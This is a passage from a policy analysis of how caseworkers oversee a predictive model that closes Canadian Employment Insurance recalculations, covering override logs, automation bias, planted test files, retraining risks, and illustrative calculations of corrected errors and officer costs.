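The final number of errors is the model's errors plus the overrides minus twice the correct overrides. For Office A this is 100 + 50 − 80 = 70. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct, which is hard to achieve when the model is usually right. Officers who overrode 50 cases at random would be correct about five times, so the staff in Office B add errors even though they do twice as well as chance.

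A useful report would give the share of overrides that were right (80% in Office A, 20% in Office B) and the share of the model's errors that officers corrected (40% in Office A, 10% in Office B). It should also give the money involved, because one override that restores $6,300 to an underpaid claimant may matter more than several that adjust a benefit by a few dollars.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 5% to 2%, the model may have improved, or officers may have stopped checking its results. Even the Polish rate of 1% could have been fine if the computer had put only one person in 100 in the wrong group.

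The share of overrides that were right is easy to measure, because a second officer can recheck all 50. Finding the errors that officers accepted takes more work, since they are among the 950 cases nobody overrode. Rechecking a random 200 of these in each office would find about 13 errors in Office A and 19 in Office B. With samples this small, the intervals for the error rates overlap (about 3% to 10% and 5% to 14%), so the agency would need several hundred more checks to be sure which office missed more.

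### What each log entry needs

An agency needs more than a record that someone overrode the model to tell Office A from Office B. The table lists what each log entry should contain and what Employment and Social Development Canada's 2024 assessment discloses about each item.

| Entry | What it helps to find out | EI assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether errors began with an update | In the audit trail |
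| Model's output | What the officer disagreed with | In the audit trail |
| Officer's decision | Whether the benefit went up or down, and by how much | An override log exists, but its contents aren't public |
| Reason | Whether the model lacked data, misread it or applied the wrong rule | Not stated |
| How the case reached the officer | Whether it came from a spot check, an inquiry or the queue | Not stated |
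| Later verified outcome | Whether the officer was right | Not stated |

The override rate depends heavily on how cases reach the officer. In the earlier example of 100,000 recalculations, officers receive 15,000 cases in which the model predicts a change, and 9,000 of these turn out not to change. If the department counts each of those 9,000 as an override and adds 40 overrides from 850 spot checks, the combined override rate is 57%. The rate for spot checks alone is 4.7%. Only the lower rate describes closures, and the department can't calculate it from the log unless the log records how each case reached the officer.

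The agency also has to record the cases in which an officer agreed with the model, because it can't calculate an override rate without them. If officers have to give a reason only when they disagree, agreeing is quicker, which may tempt busy staff to agree. The agency could reduce this temptation by offering a short list of reasons and by asking officers to explain a random share of their agreements too.

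The verified outcome should come from a second officer who doesn't know what the model predicted or what the first officer decided. If managers recheck only overrides, officers learn that disagreeing with the model attracts attention, and fear of that attention held Polish staff back. If managers also recheck some agreements, a missed error can count against an officer just as a mistaken override can.

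Employment and Social Development Canada also answered in the assessment that there is no mechanism for user feedback, no record of who an authorised decision-maker is, and no record in the audit trail of changes to the system.

That last answer is hard to reconcile with another, that the department keeps an up-to-date log of all changes to the model and the system. Perhaps it keeps the two records separately. If so, someone investigating a sudden rise in overrides would have to match the version number in the audit trail to the change log, which would work as long as both records use the same numbers.

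The audit trail identifies the legal authority for a decision but not who may exercise it. The department also said it has no process to grant, monitor and revoke permission to use the system. An auditor might be unable to tell from the trail alone whether the person who overrode a prediction was authorized to do so, although the override log may record this.

### Why the log is a poor teacher

An agency with thousands of logged decisions will be tempted to retrain its model on them. For EI, the logged cases would already be a skewed sample, because most come from the queue and some from people who suspected a mistake.

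Treating officers' decisions as correct when training a new model would also put errors into the training data. In Office A, these would be the 60 model errors that officers accepted and the ten wrong overrides, a total of 70 wrong answers in 1,000. Office B's log contains 130 wrong answers, more than the old model gave.

Training on the overrides alone would be no better. The old model was wrong in 80% of Office A's overridden cases but in only 10% of all its cases, so the new model could learn to change benefits far too often. Neither approach can teach it about errors that officers don't recognise.

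Officers' biases would go into the training data too. Suppose officers expect claimants from one group to be wrong about what they are owed, and so accept "no change" more readily in their cases. The log would then contain too few corrections for that group, and the new model would close more of the group's cases. Officers would see fewer of those cases in the queue, and the next log would contain even fewer corrections.

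The agency should therefore retrain the model on verified outcomes from a random sample, weighted as in a spot check, and use the override log to find faults. If several officers give the same reason for an override, such as a second employer missing from the model's data, a developer knows what to investigate. Such notes might have exposed the false zeros in Allegheny sooner.

### Planting cases with known answers

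Airport security directly tests whether screeners are still paying attention. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray picture of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener notices. The screener then learns that it was a test. Real weapons are so rare that a screener could miss most of them for years without anyone finding out, whereas planted images give a result within weeks.

The EI program could do the same with claims in which a corrected record should have changed the benefit and senior officers have already agreed on the right answer. The system would wrongly display "no change" and send each file to an officer as an ordinary spot check. If officers found 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would be about 72% to 88%.

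The department could also measure automation bias directly by giving the same files to other officers without any prediction. Suppose 80 of 100 officers find the error when they see no prediction, and 60 of 100 find it when the screen shows "no change". The difference of 20 percentage points is the effect of the wrong prediction, with an interval of about 8 to 32 points. A difference close to zero would be good evidence that officers aren't simply deferring to the model, which is the kind of proof Green wants before an agency relies on human oversight.

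The test needs some planted files in which the model is right. Otherwise an officer who overrode everything would get a perfect score, and the department would reward the habit that makes Office B's decisions worse than they would be without overrides.

Planted errors should also be rare. In the earlier example, 850 spot checks contain about 40 wrong closures, or 4.7%. Adding 100 planted ones would raise the share to almost 15%, and officers who keep finding errors are likely to look harder for them. The measured detection rate would then overstate how often officers catch errors in ordinary work. Spreading the planted files over a longer period would reduce this effect, but the department would wait longer for a result.

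The test files would have to look real without affecting real people. The system should intercept an officer's decision on a test file before it changes a payment, creates a debt or sends a letter. Officers should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests, and should learn the correct answer soon after each one. This would give them the feedback that the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment said they lacked. Managers would do better to use the results to find which kinds of error officers miss than to discipline individuals, because an officer who fears a bad score may start overriding the model just to be safe.

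## How many wrong closures the three safeguards would correct together

Officers who catch 80% of the errors they see will still leave most wrong closures uncorrected if few of those files reach them. A spot check or an inquiry has to bring the file back, and an officer then has to find the mistake and override the model. A simple formula combines these steps:

corrected = E × [s + (1 − s) × q] × d

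E is the number of wrong closures, and s is the share of closures that officers spot-check. q is the chance that a client with a wrong closure makes an inquiry, and d is the chance that the officer finds and corrects the error. The part in square brackets is the share of wrong closures that reach an officer. There, q applies only to files that escaped the spot check, which avoids counting anyone twice. The formula also assumes that every inquiry leads to a full recalculation, as the department promises in English.

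### A batch of 40,000

The real values are not public, so these inputs are illustrative. Suppose that Employment and Social Development Canada closed 40,000 claims because its first model predicted no change, and that 10% of those closures were wrong. That error rate is pessimistic, since closing files at random would produce about the same rate. Suppose also that officers spot-check 1% of closures, 3% of clients inquire, and officers find 80% of the errors in the files they recalculate.

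There are then 4,000 wrong closures. Spot checks reach 40 of them, and about 119 of the other 3,960 clients inquire. Officers see about 159 wrong closures and correct 127. The remaining 3,873 people still have the wrong benefit. If the worker with the corrected record was one of the 4,000, she had about a 3% chance of getting her closure corrected.

The 80% isn't based on the 81% processing accuracy reported by the Government of Canada, because that figure doesn't measure how often officers notice other people's mistakes.

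The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Scenario | Corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 127 | 3,873 |
| No spot checks | 96 | 3,904 |
| No inquiries | 32 | 3,968 |
| Officers find half of the errors | 79 | 3,921 |
| Officers find every error | 159 | 3,841 |
| Officers spot-check 10% of closures | 406 | 3,594 |
| 30% of clients inquire | 982 | 3,018 |
| Officers reopen the whole batch | 3,200 | 800 |
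| Only 1% of closures are wrong | 13 | 387 |

Because so few files reach officers, even perfect detection would correct wrong closures for only 32 more people than in the base case. More inquiries would help much more, because 97% of the affected clients don't inquire. But a 30% response rate to a notice is optimistic. At 23%, the rate for the simplified letter in the American tax-credit trial, officers would correct about 760 wrong closures.

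Raising the spot-check share by one percentage point corrects wrong closures for 31 more people, and raising the inquiry rate by one point does so for 32 more. If clients with correct closures inquire just as often, each extra point in the inquiry rate also requires officers to do about 400 recalculations. A notice is more efficient than extra spot checks only if it prompts people with wrong closures to inquire more often than people with correct ones.

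Suppose 30% of the people with wrong closures ask for a review, but only 10% of the others do. Including the 400 spot checks, officers would do about 5,150 recalculations to correct 982 wrong closures, or about five for each correction. If 30% of both groups asked, officers would do 12,280, or 12.5 for each correction. This difference is another reason to show clients the old and new employment figures in any letter.

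### What reopening the batch adds

The 400 spot checks in the base case correct about 32 errors on their own. If their results lead the department to reopen the batch, officers correct 3,200.

Even a 28% chance that the department would reopen the batch would therefore raise the expected number of corrections to about 980, the same as if 30% of clients inquired. With no chance of reopening, it would be 127. The department has not published an error rate at which it would reopen a batch, so nobody outside it can say where between these figures the true expected number falls.

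Doing 40,000 recalculations would be considerable work, but possible. Each of the 2,038 officers trained for complex reviews in March 2025 would have about 20 to do, compared with 59 for each of the 681 such officers in March 2023. The Government of Canada also reports that officers who switch between answering calls and processing claims completed 543,305 work items in 2024–25. The 40,000 recalculations would equal about 7% of that number, though many of those items may have been quicker than a full recalculation.

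Time limits could considerably reduce the 3,200 corrections, since the Government of Canada's guidance requires officers to finish each claim before its limit passes. Suppose the claims in a batch have between zero and 36 months left, spread evenly, and the department takes six months to check the sample and another six to finish the recalculations. If it finished all the files together at the end, a third would be too late and officers would correct about 2,130. Checking closures every month and starting with the claims closest to the limit would let officers correct some of the others in time.

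Nearly all of the original backlog is now past the ordinary time limit for reopening, so the 3,200 is only what an earlier reopening could have achieved for a batch of this size.

### If only 1% of closures are wrong

The same safeguards look more reasonable if the model makes fewer mistakes. If 1% of closures are wrong, the batch contains 400 errors and officers correct about 13. That is still only 3% of the errors, because the number corrected is proportional to E, but 387 people are left with the wrong benefit instead of 3,873.

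Reopening the batch would now take 125 recalculations for each correction, ten times as many as before. Officers could probably help more people by working on new claims or on cases where the model predicts a change. The department could then reasonably leave the batch closed, keep taking random samples, and tell clients that they can ask for a review.

A 1% rate would require a good model, however. If 10% of recalculations should change the benefit and the model recognises 90% of the unchanged claims, it must also detect about 92% of the real changes. The department's published accuracy figure doesn't show that the model does this. Finding three errors in a sample of 400 would be encouraging, but the true rate could still be almost 3% after allowing for sampling error and errors the officers missed.

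### Two batches with the same inquiry log

The department can't determine from client inquiries alone which of these situations it is in. Suppose a batch has 4,000 wrong closures and 3% of all clients inquire. Officers receive 1,200 inquiries and correct 96 errors.

Suppose another batch has only 400 wrong closures, but the people affected are good at noticing the errors. Thirty percent of them inquire, along with 2.7% of everyone else. Officers again receive about 1,200 inquiries and correct 96 errors. The inquiry and override logs would look the same for both batches, although one has ten times as many wrong closures as the other.

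A random sample of 400 closures would easily distinguish the two batches, because officers would find about 32 errors in the first and three in the second. The department could then reopen the first batch and leave the second closed. Without the sample, it might treat the 96 overrides as proof that inquiries were catching the model's mistakes, even though inquiries caught fewer than one in 40 of the mistakes in the first batch.

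### Money and officer time

The average loss of $900 published by Employment and Social Development Canada covers only missed increases, and the department hasn't said what share of wrong closures were missed increases. If all 4,000 were, clients would be short $3.6 million. The amount would be $1.8 million if half were, and $900,000 if a quarter were.

The next table shows how much of this money officers would return to underpaid clients if underpaid and overpaid clients were equally likely to inquire, officers found both kinds of error equally often, and the time limit hadn't passed.

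| Share of wrong closures that are missed increases | Base case | 30% inquire | Whole batch reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $29,000 | $221,000 | $720,000 |
| 50% | $57,000 | $442,000 | $1.44 million |
| 100% | $114,000 | $884,000 | $2.88 million |
| **Officer time at $60 per recalculation** | **$95,000** | **$737,000** | **$2.4 million** |

The $60 is a rough stand-in, because there is no published cost or time for a recalculation. It comes from Employment and Social Development Canada's *Evaluation of Employment Insurance (EI) Automation and Modernization* (2016), which put regional processing salaries at $59.88 per claim in 2011–12. The evaluators warned that they had too little financial data to fully understand processing costs. The figure is old, covers only salaries, and averages over claims that were partly or fully automated. A recalculation by an experienced officer today probably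 costs more.

If a recalculation costs $60 in officer time and 10% of closures are wrong, each correction costs about $750. If every error is a missed increase, that is less than the $900 the client gets back. If only half are, the department spends about $1,500 for each underpaid client it helps. When 1% of closures are wrong, it spends about $7,500 for each underpaid client it helps, even if every error is a missed increase. Doubling the cost of a recalculation would double these costs.

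In each row of the table, the ratio of money returned to officer time is the same for all three arrangements. Reopening everything takes much more officer time than the base case, but returns proportionately more money. Whether it is good value depends on how often closures are wrong, which the department can learn from the small sample.

These sums are useful for deciding where officers should spend their time, but the department owes a client a missing $300 even if finding it costs more than that.

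Not every correction helps the client, because the program recovers overpayments. Random spot checks will find missed increases and decreases in proportion to their numbers, but inquiries may not. Suppose half of the 4,000 errors are missed increases, and 5% of underpaid clients inquire but only 1% of overpaid ones do. The total is still 127 corrections, but about 95 are increases and 32 are decreases. If clients with the largest losses are the most likely to ask, inquiries will also return more money than readers would estimate from the table.

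### When the model and the officer miss the same thing

So far, officers in the example have had the same 80% chance of finding every error. In practice some errors are much harder to find, and the model may miss the same ones. For example, neither the officer nor the model has a record that an employer never sent. Statisticians call this correlated failure, because one check is more likely to fail when the other has.

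Suppose 800 of the 4,000 wrong closures involve a missing record, and officers find only 20% of these but 95% of the other 3,200. They still find 80% overall, so reopening the batch still corrects 3,200 closures. But only 160 of the corrected closures involve a missing record, and the other 3,040 are ordinary errors.

If a second officer reviewed each case independently, the two reviews in this example would find 87% of errors, including nearly all the ordinary ones but only 36% of those with a missing record. They would find 96% if every error had the same 80% chance of being found in each review. The true figure could well be lower than 87%, since a second officer who sees the same incomplete file is likely to reach the same answer as the first.

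Correlated failure can also lead the department to underestimate the error rate. If the true rate is 10% and officers find 80% of errors, they would report errors in 8% of spot checks. But if the department had tested their accuracy only with planted files that contained complete records, it would think they found 95% of errors. It would then estimate the true rate as 8% divided by 0.95, or 8.4%, which is too low. The planted files also need to include cases with missing documents.

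There is some reason to expect this problem in EI. In the departmental study of late records, cited by the Government of Canada, 2.38% of the records used on claims arrived late enough to affect processing significantly. Staff also repeatedly fail to follow up on missing information, so officers probably decide some claims from incomplete files. No published figures show how often this leads to a wrong closure.

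The model may also have learned from past recalculations in which officers overlooked a change. It would then tend to close similar cases, and an officer doing a spot check might overlook the change too. Hiding the prediction wouldn't help, because the officer would make this mistake even without the model's influence.

Some of the spot checks should therefore use information from outside the file. Checking with known employers, as payment accuracy reviewers do, can reveal wrong figures but may not reveal an employer who never sent a record. Officers could ask the client about other jobs or compare the file with tax data. According to the 2016 evaluation by Employment and Social Development Canada, Service Canada already checks some claimant and employer information with the Canada Revenue Agency. Using outside information in a random part of the 400 checks would show how many errors an ordinary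 recalculation misses.
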